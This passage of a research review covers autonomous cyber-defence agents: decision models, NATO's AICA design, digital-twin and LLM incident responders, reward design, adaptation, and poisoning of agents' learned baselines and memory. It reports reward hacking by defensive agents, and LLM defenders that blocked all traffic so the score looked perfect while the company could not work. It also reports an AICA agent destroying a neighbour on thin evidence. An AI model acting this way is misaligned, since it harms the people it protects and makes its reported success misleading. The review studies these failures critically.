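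The problem is harder still when the intruder reacts to the defence. An intruder who guesses that large transfers trigger isolation can copy the files in small batches that look like ordinary work. *Optimal Security Response to Network Intrusions in IT Systems* (2025) therefore models intrusion response as a game between a defender and an attacker, in which only the defender has to guess the state. If the attacker's strategy is fixed, the defender again faces a partially observable decision process. The game is zero-sum, meaning that whatever one player gains, the other loses. This is a simplification, since a company that isolates a healthy server harms itself without necessarily benefiting the intruder.

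Hicks, Bates and colleagues (2026) report that simulators for defensive agents have mostly used attackers with fixed strategies. In *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence*, a paper based on a workshop with 25 specialists, they warn that defences developed against simple, predictable attackers will be brittle in real use. They also criticise the common assumption that attacker and defender take turns in steps of equal length. On a real network, scanning a machine or restoring a service may take seconds or many minutes, and the intruder keeps working meanwhile.

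### The decision cycle in NATO's architecture

A decision process sets out what an agent should calculate, but not which parts of a program should do the work. *Autonomous Intelligent Cyber-defense Agent (AICA) Reference Architecture Release 2.0* (Kott, Théron and colleagues, 2019) divides the work into functions that run in a cycle. It is the NATO design for agents that may have to work alone on military equipment.

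In the first step of the cycle, sensing, the agent collects data about its own condition, the computers it protects and their surroundings, removes duplicates and puts the rest into a common format. In the next step, world state identification, it compares these data with records of normal behaviour and estimates what is wrong.

Kott and colleagues illustrate both functions with an invented attack on a vehicle. Malicious software enters the vehicle's management system during maintenance and tries to connect to the battle management system, which the crew use to exchange information about their mission. The agent detects the unusual connection and flags both systems as possibly compromised. When the malware also tries to reach the radio system, the agent judges it more likely that the vehicle management system is compromised, because both connections came from there. This is an example of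 belief updating, described without calculations. The malware then takes over the radio system, but the agent's sensors don't detect the takeover, so the agent has to plan with incomplete information.

Planning uses two functions. One takes a state and lists the actions feasible in it. The other takes a state and an action and predicts the states that could follow. Suppose the vehicle is in combat, a system file has changed and there has been an unfamiliar radio transmission. The feasible actions might be to do nothing, shut down one radio or shut down the entire computer system. Shutting down the radio might lead to a state in which a weapon malfunctions. The agent applies both functions again to each predicted state, which produces a tree of possible futures.

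Such a tree soon becomes too large to search. If each state has three feasible actions and each action has three possible results, the tree has nine branches at every step and 59,049 paths after five. Kott and colleagues acknowledge that the agent would probably have to discard many branches without following them to the end, so it may miss the best plan.

In action selection, the agent compares the plans by how well their predicted outcomes meet its goals, and also by their speed and risk. The goals might include keeping the vehicle's information intact, keeping the crew safe and completing the mission, and their relative importance can change during the mission. If the situation is urgent, the agent picks one of the first plans it receives. Otherwise it can wait for more. This departure from a strict search for the lowest expected loss is reasonable because calculation takes time, and in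 combat a fairly good plan now may lead to a smaller loss than an excellent one a minute later.

The agent then executes the first action of the plan, checks that the action was completed and monitors its side effects. It then resumes planning from the state it observes, since its prediction may have been wrong. If an action has dangerous effects and the agent cannot adjust it, the agent contacts other agents, a command centre or a human operator about changing the plan. A learning function uses the results to improve later predictions.

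An appendix to the architecture describes 28 seconds of an invented attack from one agent's perspective. The agent detects suspicious activity and asks its command centre for instructions, then two neighbouring agents for advice. When no reply arrives in time, it confines the suspected malware to a decoy system where it can monitor the malware's behaviour. It chooses this over a destructive action because it isn't confident in its diagnosis, much as the agent in the file-server example restricts traffic at moderate values of *p*.

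The agent is less careful when one of its neighbours then sends a late reply with an invalid signature. It concludes that the neighbour has been taken over, and overwrites it with a fresh copy of itself. But a transmission fault could also have made the signature invalid, or an enemy could have forged the message to make one defensive agent attack another. An agent that followed the expected-cost rule would have to give these explanations some probability, and would count the loss of a healthy neighbour as a cost.

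The scenario's timings are illustrative, and the architecture is a design whose hardest parts are still unsolved. The research challenges that Kott and colleagues list include how to shape an agent's behaviour through goals and how to detect when the agent departs from those goals.

### Testing a diagnosis on a copy of the network

An agent can predict the effects of an action more easily if it can first try the action on a digital twin, a working copy of the network with the same kinds of machines, services and connections. *Hierarchical Agentic Incident Response with Digital-Twin-Validated Attack Inference* (Gao, Chen and Li, 2026) describes a system that uses a digital twin to check both what the attacker has done and what the defender proposes to do.

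The system first has to work out the attack. It uses a language model with 14 billion parameters, which Gao and colleagues fine-tuned on examples from a collection of about 68,000 security incidents. The model reads a description of the network and the alerts, then proposes a sequence of attack steps and the machine each step targeted. The digital twin replays this attack. If the replay compromises different machines or sets off different alerts from those in the real incident, the system returns the differences to the model, which revises its proposal once.

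The revision helped with some attack steps and made no difference to others. In one scenario, the attacker exploited a known flaw to gain higher privileges on a machine. The model included this step in 15 per cent of its 20 predictions before the revision and 65 per cent afterwards. Even in the easiest scenario, the revised predictions contained on average only 60 per cent of the attacker's actions.

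The system then decides which machine to recover first. It penalises each action by the time it takes multiplied by the number of machines still awaiting recovery, because all of them have to wait. It assumes that each machine recovers independently of the others, so it tracks a separate probability for each one. This replaces billions of combinations with a short list of numbers, though real machines often depend on one another. The planner compares only the sequences it can make by rearranging up to three machines at the top of its list.

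For the chosen machine, a second version of the model proposes two actions and generates two ways recovery could continue after each. Another language model turns these into commands, and the digital twin runs them. An action receives an infinite cost if any of its command plans fails. Otherwise, its cost is the average running time of its two continuations. The system chooses the action with the lower cost. This follows the expected-cost rule, but estimates the expected cost from a small sample instead of calculating an exact sum.

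Gao and colleagues tested the system on a network of about 33 connected components, in three scenarios named novice, experienced and expert after the attacker's skill. They compared it with three general-purpose language models. A recovery counted as successful if it completed six stages (containment, assessment, preservation of evidence, eviction of the attacker, hardening and restoration of service) and its commands worked in the twin.

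| Scenario | Gao and colleagues' system | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 90% | 72% | 68% | 71% |
| Experienced | 88% | 66% | 62% | 67% |
| Expert | 86% | 59% | 55% | 60% |

The gains range from 18 to 31 percentage points. The 31-point gain is over the weakest of the three models in the expert scenario. Against the strongest model in each scenario, the gains were 18, 21 and 26 points, which are still large.

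The digital twin is also the main reason for caution, because all the recoveries took place in it and none on a working company network. The system rejects commands that fail in the twin, and recoveries are also judged there, so the results can't reveal errors caused by differences between the twin and a real network. Gao and colleagues do not state how many recovery trials the percentages are based on, so it is hard to judge how much of each gap is due to chance.

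The system also minimises only time and gives every machine the same weight, so an hour's delay to the payroll server counts no more than an hour's delay to a spare printer. In the model, a machine stays safe once it has recovered, but a real intruder who still held the backup account could log in again.

Finally, planning was slow, averaging 80 minutes in the novice scenario and 107 in the expert one, longer than any of the other models. CrowdStrike reported that intruders in 2024 took an average of 48 minutes to move to a second machine. The method therefore looks better suited to careful recovery than to the first minutes of containment, when a simpler rule could act while the planner was still working.

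### When the goal is badly stated

An agent that picks the response with the lowest expected cost can still choose badly if the costs it uses are wrong. Suppose the company tells its agent only to prevent intrusions, so the agent assigns no cost to lost work. In the file-server example, isolating the server now costs 0, restricting its traffic costs 30*p* and doing nothing costs 100*p*. The agent will therefore isolate the server whenever *p* is above zero.

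If 500 machines each had a 1 per cent chance of being compromised, the agent would shut down the whole company to deal with about five intrusions. With the original costs, it would leave all the machines alone, because isolating them would cost 10,000 and leaving them alone has an expected cost of 500. Hermans's definition does not rule out the shutdown, because the agent's beliefs are accurate and it has achieved its goal. The people who wrote the goal left out the company's need for working computers.

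The same omission can occur in the simulators where agents learn to defend networks. These agents receive rewards, which are costs with the sign reversed. Hicks and colleagues note that if a simulator contains no ordinary users, the agent may learn to defend the network well while seriously disrupting normal traffic. They use the established term "reward hacking" for an agent that maximises its score without providing a valid defence.

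Less obvious faults come from giving the same score to outcomes that differ in importance. Hicks and colleagues describe a typical scheme in which the agent loses 2 points when a machine is compromised, loses 1 for restoring a machine and gains 0.1 for leaving the network alone. These scores are the same for every machine, so the agent has no reason to save the payroll server before a computer in the visitors' lounge.

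Mujtaba, Ravichandran and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment of Autonomous Cyber Defense Agents via Adaptive Policy Shaping*, created such a fault on purpose. In their simulated network of 16 machines, the defender lost 1 point at each step for every compromised server and 10 points whenever the attacker disrupted a machine, with smaller losses for ordinary computers. They left three important servers out of the score: the database server, the front-end server and the one that checks logins. The defender trained on this score earned the highest reward of all those they compared. But when the attacker targeted the three servers, the damage was comparable to that under a defender that only watched.

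Nothing in the score gave the agent a reason to protect those servers, so the failure is unsurprising. More importantly, the failure did not show in the score, so anyone who judged the agents by average reward would have picked the one that abandoned the database. Hicks and colleagues recommend checking what happens on the network itself, such as which machines the attacker reaches and where the agent acts.

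To correct the fault without retraining the agent, Mujtaba and colleagues combined its choices with a second set of preferences that favoured protecting the omitted servers. An operator can adjust the relative weight of the two while the agent is in use. Full weight on the new preferences protected those servers far better, but lowered the original score because the agent neglected other machines. Another version switched to the new preferences only when one of the important servers was under attack. The agent then didn't neglect other machines all the time, but the switch came a step after the damage had begun. Both versions also depend on someone knowing which servers matter.

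Adding a penalty for disruption, the obvious fix, can cause new problems. The simulator in *Ask the Expert* (2026) penalises agents both for compromised machines and for interrupting harmless services. Because the agent receives only a combined score, it is hard to tell how much good any one action did. Simple agents then tend either to hesitate while the intruder moves between machines or to disrupt critical services blindly.

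A company can also limit the agent's actions, whatever their calculated cost. In the NATO design, rules of engagement control destructive actions such as deleting software, and the agent may take them only on the computer where it resides. In the file-server example, the company could require the agent to get an operator's approval before isolating the server. At *p* = 0.6, the agent would then restrict the server's traffic while it waited, at an expected cost of 23, compared with 20 for isolation. Even if the server were certainly compromised, restricting traffic instead of isolating it would add only 15 to the cost. The approval requirement would prevent an agent with badly chosen costs from isolating the server on its own.

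## How does a defensive agent adapt to attackers, networks and users?

The probabilities and costs in the file-server example would not stay accurate for long. The agent assumed that 20 per cent of clean servers send large batches of files abroad, but that figure would rise if the company opened a foreign office. It also assumed that 70 per cent of compromised servers do so, which would fall if intruders learned to send small batches. An adaptive agent would notice such changes and correct its estimates.

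In the stolen-password case, the agent adapts to the attacker if it starts watching the company's other service accounts after the intruder switches to the backup account. It adapts to the network if it assigns a higher penalty to isolating the second file server after the payroll department moves its work there. It adapts to the user if it learns that the night analyst always asks for an account's login history before approving an isolation and starts attaching that history to its requests.

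Many early response systems did not adapt to attackers, networks or users. *Intrusion Response Systems*, a survey from Purdue University by Foo, Glause and colleagues (2008), describes systems that look up each alert in a table of responses an administrator has entered in advance. Such tables work well if the workload is predictable and the administrator can list the likely attacks, but badly when workloads change, someone installs a new service or a software update introduces a new flaw. Other systems in the survey reason about the attack as it unfolds, and some also measure whether a response worked and use the result to guide later choices.

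An agent can adapt to the network without statistical learning. In 2002, Toth and Kruegel described a model that recorded which users and services depended on which machines. If an attacker flooded a web server with traffic from the internet, the company could block outside traffic at its outer gateway or at the gateway next to the server. Both would stop the flood, but the outer block would also cut customers off from a second web server, so the model would choose the inner one. The model updated its record when its own responses changed the network, for example by reconfiguring a firewall, but it did not track other changes, such as new software on a machine.

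### Learning from false alarms and earlier responses

At about the same time, Curtis Carver and colleagues at Texas A&M University designed a response system that learned from its own record. *Adaptation techniques for intrusion detection and intrusion response systems* (Ragsdale, Carver and colleagues, 2000) describes the adaptive part of this work.

The system divided a response among several agents. When a detector reported an attack, a master agent created an analysis agent to handle it. The analysis agent drew up a general plan within legal, ethical and practical limits, such as a ban on counterattacks. A tactics agent then turned the plan into specific actions and called the tools that carried them out. The system logged these decisions so that an administrator could review them.

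It trusted a detector less if the detector had often raised false alarms, and it favoured responses that had worked before. To illustrate the first adjustment, suppose that 45 of the last 50 alerts from one detector were genuine. A simple estimate of the probability that its next alert is genuine is 45/50, or 0.9. The agent in the file-server example isolates the server when this probability is above 0.5, so it would isolate the server after an alert from this detector. If only 10 of the last 50 alerts were genuine, the estimate would be 0.2 and the agent would only restrict the server's outbound traffic.

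The success of a response is harder to record accurately. If the intruder logs out of the accountant's account a minute after the agent disables it, the agent may record a success. But the intruder may have finished copying files or moved on to the backup account. From such records, the agent could learn to favour whichever response it tends to use just before intruders leave on their own. To avoid this, it would have to keep looking for the intruder elsewhere before recording the result.

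The agent's record of false alarms helps it adapt to the network, since a detector's errors depend largely on what ordinary users do there. Its record of past responses can help it adapt to attackers, but only to those who behave like earlier ones.

### Learning by trial and reward

In reinforcement learning, a program starts with more or less random actions, receives a score after each one, and adjusts its parameters so that actions that lead to high total scores become more likely. This can take many thousands of attempts, so defensive agents are trained in simulators, where losing a network does no harm.

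CybORG is a widely used simulator and the basis of the CAGE challenges, a series of public competitions for defensive agents that began in 2021. The second challenge simulates a company with 13 machines. An intruder starts on a staff computer and tries to move through the company's other servers to reach an operational server and disrupt it.

At each step, the agent sees four bits of information about each machine, for a total of 52 bits. Two of the bits show whether someone has just scanned the machine or tried to break into it. The other two give an estimate of whether the intruder controls it and with what rights. The agent can then examine a machine more closely, remove a malicious program, restore the machine from a clean copy or set up a decoy service.

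The score starts at zero and can only fall. At each step, the agent loses 0.1 points for every staff computer and 1 point for every server on which the intruder has administrator rights. It loses 10 points whenever the intruder disrupts the operational server. It also loses 1 point each time it restores a machine, because restoring interrupts people's work. An agent that leaves the intruder on a server for eight steps therefore loses 8 points, while one that restores the server after the first step loses 2.

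The challenge includes two scripted attackers. One knows the layout and heads straight for the operational server, while the other explores the network one part at a time. An agent can do well by learning to tell them apart in the first few steps and then using the response that worked against that attacker in training. This would look like adaptation in the results, but the agent might have no good response to a third attacker with a different plan. Hicks and colleagues warned of this brittleness.

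The format also makes it hard for the agent to adapt to a new network. If the company adds a fourteenth machine, the 52 bits have no room for it. "Restore" is a single move in the simulator, but restoring a real server takes many commands, any of which can fail.

Researchers have worked on both problems. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) cite a project that trained attackers and defenders together and produced defenders that better resisted sophisticated attackers. They also cite Farooq and Kunz, who combined reinforcement learning with learning from labelled examples to build one defender for different network layouts. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues still conclude that agents trained on simplified sets of actions cannot transfer their skill to production networks. This is a judgement on the literature by researchers who favour a different approach,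 and they did not test it by moving a trained agent from CybORG to a real network. But the difference in actions alone makes it plausible, and a good CAGE score should not count as evidence that an agent can protect a company.

### Revising a guess about the attack

More recent designs let the agent revise its understanding during an incident. *IRSDA* (Panigrahi, Patel and colleagues, 2025) proposes a response system for company networks that runs in a loop of monitoring, analysis, planning and execution, with all four steps using a shared store of knowledge. A language model suits this kind of loop because it reads logs and alerts as text, so it doesn't need a fixed number of machines or a fixed set of actions.

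Gao, Hammar and Li (2026), in *In-Context Autonomous Network Incident Response*, published in February, built an agent that tests its guess about the attack against the alerts that arrive. It predates the system described earlier that replays attacks on a digital twin, and it has no copy of the network to experiment on. Instead, a language model with 14 billion parameters predicts what each response would do. The agent works as follows:

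1. It reads the logs and guesses the attacker's tactics, choosing from a list of plausible ones such as gaining initial access or stealing passwords.
2. It estimates which of six recovery stages are complete, from containment to the restoration of services.
3. It proposes three possible actions. For each, it predicts the next state and the alerts that should follow, then simulates three ways the rest of the recovery could go.
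4. It chooses the action with the lowest average cost in these simulations.
5. It compares the alerts that arrive with the ones it predicted. If they differ significantly, it sends both sets to a larger model, GPT-5.2, which proposes a better guess about the tactics. The agent then plans again.

In the stolen-password case, the agent might first guess that the intruder only wants to copy files from one server. It would expect few alerts after isolating that server. If an alert instead showed the backup account logging in to the second server, the agent could revise its guess to include stolen passwords and movement between machines, and then disable the backup account.

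Gao and colleagues call this in-context adaptation because the new information goes into the text the model reads and leaves the model's parameters unchanged. The agent adapts to the attacker within one incident, but it starts the next incident without the revised guess unless somebody stores it.

The model was trained on 50,000 examples, each pairing a description of an incident with the correct answer, and tested on 17,600 others drawn at random from outside the training set. It predicted all six recovery stages correctly in 98 per cent of the test cases. This shows that the model can handle new examples of familiar kinds of incident, but it is weaker evidence about an unfamiliar network.

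Predicting alerts was harder. Gao and colleagues used the F1 score, which combines the share of predicted alerts that appeared with the share of actual alerts that the model predicted, with 1 as a perfect score. Scores ranged from 0.74 to 0.88 for the four most common combinations of attack tactics, but the score for normal activity was only 0.57. They attribute the low score to false alarms, which follow no pattern. This is a problem for the method because the agent revises its guess when alerts differ from its predictions. On a busy network, false alarms could lead it to revise a correct guess.

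For the main test, Gao and colleagues used ransomware, traffic floods, website attacks, multi-stage intrusions and other incidents from four public log collections. They compared the agent with three general-purpose models from 2025: DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3. They ran each method five times with different random seeds. The agent's recovery time was up to 23 per cent shorter than the other models', while all four failed about equally often.

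"Recovery time" here is a score, not a number of minutes. Each action counted as one unit, an unnecessary action as two, and a plan that never completed the recovery as 20. A successful plan of five actions, two of them unnecessary, would therefore score seven. Most of the recoveries took about five actions, so a 23 per cent improvement amounts to one or two units per incident. The agent took an average of 20 minutes to plan five actions on one high-end graphics processor, longer than the 18 minutes the analyst had left to contain an average intruder in the earlier example.

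GPT-5.2 also decided which actions were unnecessary, so the model that helped revise the agent's guesses also scored the results. It might have favoured responses that fitted its own view of the attack, but this bias is unlikely to explain much of the gain, because the revisions contributed little. When Gao and colleagues removed parts of the system one at a time, removing the training or the planning did much more harm than removing the revision step. They suspect that the recoveries were too short for revision to matter much. That may be right, but their results still support the trained planner more than adaptation to the attacker.

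### Defenders against live attackers

An intruder in a recorded log cannot react to the agent. In April 2026, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues reported experiments on cyber ranges, which are practice networks with working machines and software. An attacking agent and a defensive agent worked on the same network at the same time. Anthropic's language model Claude Opus 4.6 ran the attacker, and either the same model or a smaller one, alias2-mini, ran the defender. Most of the researchers work for Alias Robotics, which developed alias2-mini, so they had an interest in how well it did.

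The first experiments used an open-source platform and lasted 60 minutes each. The attacker scored by capturing "flags", or marker files, on the machines. On a network of six machines with no defender, it captured all six flags. With a single defender on the main web server, the attacker still captured four, because it entered through the same flaw on a second web server. When one defender had full control of every machine, the attacker captured none. The numbers were the same with alias2-mini as the defender.

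In a network of 30 machines, the attacker captured 20 flags without a defender and none when every machine had its own defender or one defender controlled them all. The defenders achieved this by blocking so much traffic that every server became unreachable. The company would have been unable to work, but the score did not reflect this because it counted only flags. The defenders had also locked down the machines before the attacker could establish itself, which shows fast preparation more than adaptation to the attacker.

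Two networks from a commercial supplier of military and government exercises had fewer machines than this but were more realistic. Sessions on them lasted hours. The supplier had never published these scenarios, so the models are unlikely to have learned them in training. The defender had 30 minutes to prepare, full documentation of the network and the administrators' passwords. The attacker had to discover the inside of the network.

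| Network | No defender | Claude Opus 4.6 defending | alias2-mini defending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology company | 11 machines lost in 4 h 11 min (best session) | 6 machines lost in 12 h 9 min | 11 machines lost in 4 h 45 min |
| Healthcare provider and government agency | 16 machines lost in about 48 h over five sessions | None lost in 6 h 53 min | None lost in 4 h 39 min |

The clearest adaptation to an attacker came on the second network, with Claude Opus 4.6 defending. The defender detected the attacker's scans after 32 minutes and blocked its address on the firewalls and mail servers within another 16 minutes. The attacker then spent about six hours trying to get round the block, for example by disguising its address and going through a remote-access gateway. It failed, even though the defender had left that gateway unsecured and had set firewall rules that would have been lost if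 the machines restarted.

On the technology company's network, the attacker adapted better than the defender. The defender changed all the users' passwords, which made the stolen ones useless. But it left the factory passwords on the monitoring system, which had recorded the commands that changed the others. The attacker logged in to the monitoring system, found an administrator's new password in the records and took control of the network. Changing the passwords still slowed the attack to about a third of its former speed.

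The number of machines lost is a poor measure of adaptation, as the alias2-mini defender shows. On the second network it lost none, but it had put its firewall rules on its own machine instead of the company's firewalls. It also watched the internal network while the attacker was working on the outer one, and looked for attacks on Windows while the attacker used Linux tools. Strong passwords and limits on repeated logins, already in place before the defender arrived, kept the attacker out. On the technology company's network, it noticed the attacker after about 20 minutes, while Claude Opus 4.6 took about two hours. In the fourth hour, however, it turned off password logins on its own machine without setting up another way in, and permanently locked itself out.

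These experiments are more informative than recorded incidents, but no defender ran more than once on either of the supplier's two networks. Language models can act differently each time, so another run might have ended differently. The attacker was also noisy despite instructions to be stealthy, and Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues accept that this probably made the defenders look better at detection than they are.

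Long sessions exposed another limit of in-context adaptation. After about eight hours, the attacker's notes had nearly reached the maximum length of text that its model could read at once. When the software compressed the notes, it lost passwords and network details, so the attacker rescanned machines. Saving findings to a separate file for each machine reduced the problem but did not remove it. A defensive agent built the same way could forget, halfway through an incident, that the intruder has access to the backup account.

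### Teaching an agent false patterns

An agent that learns from what happens on a network also learns from what intruders do there. Deliberately corrupting the data a program learns from is called poisoning. In *LLM agents security duality*, a survey of security research on language-model agents, Xu, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) list poisoning among the threats to such agents and trace research on it to the early 2010s. They also describe field data from agents used in cybersecurity as a crucial source of training data for making agents more robust. This data comes from networks where intruders operate, so a company that trains its agents on it has to consider who produced it.

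An intruder may be able to poison the agent's record of normal traffic just by changing the traffic gradually. Suppose the agent raises an alert when the file server sends out more than 1.5 times as much data as it did the night before. If the server normally sends 1 GB and the intruder increases the total by 40 per cent each night, the agent never raises an alert. The server sends more than 20 GB on the ninth night and more than 100 GB on the fourteenth, and by then the agent treats 100 GB as normal. Comparing each night with the average of a whole month would force the intruder to increase the total more slowly. If the agent also had a fixed limit of 20 GB that it could not change by itself, it would detect the intruder on the ninth night.

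An intruder could also exploit a design like Carver's, which gives less weight to a detector after false alarms. The detector in the earlier example had been right in 45 of 50 cases. If the intruder sets off 200 false alarms with harmless activity, it will have been right in 45 of 250, and the estimate falls from 0.9 to 0.18. When the real attack comes, the agent restricts the server's traffic instead of isolating the server. The agent could guard against this by treating a sudden rise in false alarms as suspicious in itself.

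These examples are calculations, not observed attacks. But one incident in the cyber-range experiments suggests how an intruder might access an agent's memory directly. In an early run, the attacker and the defender shared a machine, and the attacker read the defender's instructions, which included the administrators' passwords. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues then moved the two to separate machines. An intruder who could also write to such files could add false lessons, for example that logins by the backup account are always harmless.

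### Learning the user's mistakes

The 2026 experiments provide almost no evidence about adaptation to users. Gao and colleagues worked from recorded incidents, and Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues gave their agents no human guidance except a message to continue when one paused. The main danger is that an agent learns about its user from the user's actions, some of which are wrong.

Suppose a backup account sets off an alert every night when it logs in to copy files, and the analyst has dismissed the alert 60 nights in a row without opening it. An agent that adapts to him will stop showing it. If an intruder then uses the account, the agent will hide the alert that the analyst needs to see. Because the analyst no longer sees these alerts, he cannot correct the agent's mistake.

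The agent would be safer if it treated the analyst's preferences differently from his judgements. His wish to see the login history before he approves an isolation is a preference, and he is the authority on it. Whether an alert is harmless is a question of fact, and his 60 dismissals are poor evidence if he never investigated. The agent could instead learn the details of the harmless case, such as when the backups run and which machine starts them. It would then still raise an alert if the backup account logged in from the file server shortly after two in the morning.

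Staff changes cause a related problem. If the day analyst is cautious and the night analyst approves everything, an agent with a single model of "the user" may ask too many questions at night or too few during the day. Separate models would fit each analyst better, but they would also preserve each one's bad habits, which could then affect how the agent interprets ambiguous orders. The company could limit the damage by having a second person review what the agent has learned from each analyst before the agent acts on it.

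## How do operators' instructions go wrong during an incident?

An analyst can give an order that is wrong in a new way, even to an agent that knows his habits well. Hermans named three faults to expect in a user's instructions: conflicting goals, omitted information and ambiguity. In an Internet search, a bad instruction usually wastes only a little time. During an intrusion, the facts change by the minute and the operator often knows only some of them, so three more faults become important: a wrong target, outdated information, and a sound order given at the wrong time.

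| Fault | Instruction to the defensive agent | What is wrong with it |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicting goals | "Cut the payroll server off from the network, but make sure staff can still use it." | The agent can't do both |
| Omitted information | "Restore the file server from a backup." | The analyst gives no date, and a copy made after the break-in could bring back the intruder's hidden program |
| Ambiguity | "Take the file server off the network." | The company has two file servers |
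| Wrong target | "Isolate the engineering file server." | The intruder is on the accounts file server |
| Outdated information | "Disable the accountant's account, since that's the only one the intruder has." | This stopped being true when the intruder found the backup account's password |
| Wrong time | "Wipe the second server and reinstall it." | This may be right later, but nobody has yet copied the server's memory |

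An agent could notice the conflict over the payroll server from the wording alone, and could find the ambiguity by checking a list of the company's machines. The order to isolate the engineering file server is harder to recognise as wrong, because it is clear, complete and within the analyst's authority. The agent can tell that it is wrong only if it has some idea of where the intruder is.

The faults also overlap. The analyst in the stolen-password case leaves out the backup account because his information is out of date. The agent has the missing fact and needs to tell him, because asking him whether he has forgotten anything would not help.

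### Good measures at the wrong time

A badly timed order can be hard to recognise because it may be exactly what a textbook recommends. In September 2020, the cybersecurity authorities of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States published joint advisory AA20-245A, which appears in Canada as the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Technical Approaches to Uncovering and Remediating Malicious Activity* (2020). The authorities observed that administrators who suspect a break-in are often tempted to act immediately. Doing so can alter data that would have shown what the intruder did, and can warn the intruder, who may then hide the evidence or do something more damaging, such as setting off ransomware.

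An order like the one to wipe the second server can destroy evidence. A computer's memory holds the running programs and their open connections, and its contents disappear when the machine restarts. If the intruder's program exists only in memory, wiping the server removes both the program and the best record of which accounts it used. The company may then never learn whether the intruder has a third password. The authorities therefore advise defenders to collect logs and other evidence first, and only then to act against the intruder, without revealing the discovery.

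Blocking the attacker's server too early can also backfire. An intruder's program often takes its commands from a server on the Internet. Blocking that server's address should cut the program off, but the authorities point out that such servers are cheap and easy to replace. Suppose programs on five of the company's machines all contact the same address every ten minutes. While that address stays in use, the company can identify all five from the firewall's log. If the company blocks the address after finding only two, the intruder can switch the other three to a new address that nobody at the company recognises.

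The WannaCry ransomware of 2017 was an unusual case in which blocking could do direct harm. According to BT, its programmers had included a "kill switch". The ransomware tried to contact a particular Internet domain, and researchers found that they could use this to halt its spread. Get Safe Online's *Ransomware WannaCry guidance for enterprise administrators* reproduces advice from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre that companies should not block the domains, "unlike most malware infections". Companies could also direct the domain names to their own server, as long as it accepted the connection. An analyst who ordered an agent to block every address the ransomware contacted would have disabled the kill switch.

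Resetting passwords too early causes a problem similar to blocking too early. The intruder probably has several passwords, so resetting one warns them without locking them out. The authorities expect the intruder to use another stolen password, create a new account or forge the electronic tickets that prove a user has logged in. Suppose the intruder has passwords for the accountant, the backup account and an administrator. If the analyst resets the first at 2:20, the second at 2:50 and the third at 3:30, the intruder has over an hour after the first reset to create a fourth account. If he resets all three at 3:30, the intruder loses them at the same time.

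Some resets also have to follow an exact procedure. On many company networks that run Windows, an account called krbtgt encrypts and signs login tickets, so an intruder who steals its password can forge them. The authorities say defenders must reset this password twice, because the system keeps the last two. Defenders must also let the first reset spread to the other login servers before starting the second. An order to "reset the krbtgt password" omits both points. An agent that obeyed it literally would leave the stolen password usable, and one that carried out both resets at once could disrupt logins across the company.

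Later in the same document, the authorities recommend blocking known malicious domains and forcing password resets, so they object only to doing these things too soon. But they want companies to repair known flaws in machines exposed to the Internet immediately, starting with the flaw the intruder used, if known. If it is important not to alert the intruder, they suggest reducing an affected account's privileges instead of disabling it. In the stolen-password case, the agent could let the backup account keep reading files but stop it from changing any. This might work as an interim measure, although an intruder could still notice it.

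An agent could also make two other mistakes on the authorities' list. One is to touch the attacker's servers, for example by pinging them or looking up their names. If an analyst tells the agent to "find out what this server is", the agent could alert the intruder by visiting the server, which the analyst probably doesn't intend. The other mistake is to discuss the response over the network under investigation. If the agent sends the analyst a clarifying question by company email, an intruder who can read the analyst's mailbox learns which servers the defenders suspect. The agent and the analyst should therefore exchange questions and answers over a separate channel.

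The advisory rests on the judgement of experienced responders, without experiments or counts of cases. It does not specify how long defenders should wait before they block or reset anything. Waiting makes most sense against a patient intruder who has several ways back in, and much less sense once ransomware is encrypting files, since the damage grows every minute and the intruder has little left to hide.

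Newer official guidance still stresses the order of steps. *Eviction Strategies Tool Released* (2025) describes a free planning tool released in July 2025 by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency that helped write the advisory. The tool combines a database of countermeasures with a web application that builds a plan suited to the intruder's methods. MeriTalk, a government technology news site, quotes CISA's Jermaine Roebuck as saying that organisations have struggled with "the correct sequencing of actions". His remark supports the advisory's general approach but doesn't repeat its specific warnings about early blocking and resets.

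Defenders can also act too soon at the end of an incident. In GovCIO's *A common cyberattack mistake is not reporting quickly enough*, a US federal official warns against returning to normal operations before a full analysis. "Put the file server back online" is a sound order once the defenders have removed the intruder, but if they give it before then, the intruder may regain control of the server.

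### Two mistaken commands at large companies

Detailed public accounts of a single bad command are rare, and two of the best come from Amazon and Facebook. In both cases, authorised staff were doing routine technical work and no attacker was involved. The cases are still useful because they show how a legitimate command can do great damage within moments.

On 28 February 2017, a fault slowed the billing system of S3, the file-storage service of Amazon's cloud business, AWS. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon S3 Service Disruption in the Northern Virginia (US-EAST-1)*, an authorised employee was following an established procedure to remove a few servers, but entered one of the command's inputs incorrectly and removed many more. Some of these servers supported the system that records where every file is stored, and others the system that allocates space for new files. Both systems had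 to be completely restarted, which AWS had not done in its larger regions for many years.

The error happened at 9:37 in the morning. Customers could not retrieve files until a partial recovery at 12:26, and the service did not return to normal until 1:54 in the afternoon, more than four hours after the command. For the first two hours, AWS could not update the page that tells customers about faults, because the software for editing it depended on S3.

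This was a wrong-target error, and a check on the person's identity, permissions or procedure would not have caught it. AWS changed the tool so that it removes servers more slowly and will not take any system below its minimum capacity. If a system has 100 servers and needs at least 80, for example, the tool will now stop after removing 20, whatever number someone types. A person could still remove ten of the wrong servers, but the limit caps the damage without the tool having to work out what the person meant.

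According to Facebook (2021), engineers doing routine maintenance on 4 October 2021 issued a command to assess the spare capacity of its backbone, the network that links its data centres. The command unintentionally shut down every connection in the backbone, which cut the data centres off from each other and from the Internet. An automatic audit tool should have stopped the command, but a bug in the tool let it through.

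Facebook did not explain what in the command caused the shutdown, so the error is difficult to assign to one of the six faults. The engineers knew what they wanted, but the command did something else. To catch such a mistake, a checker has to predict what a command will do, and its prediction can be wrong. A company that relies on one checker may also become less careful because it expects the checker to catch mistakes.

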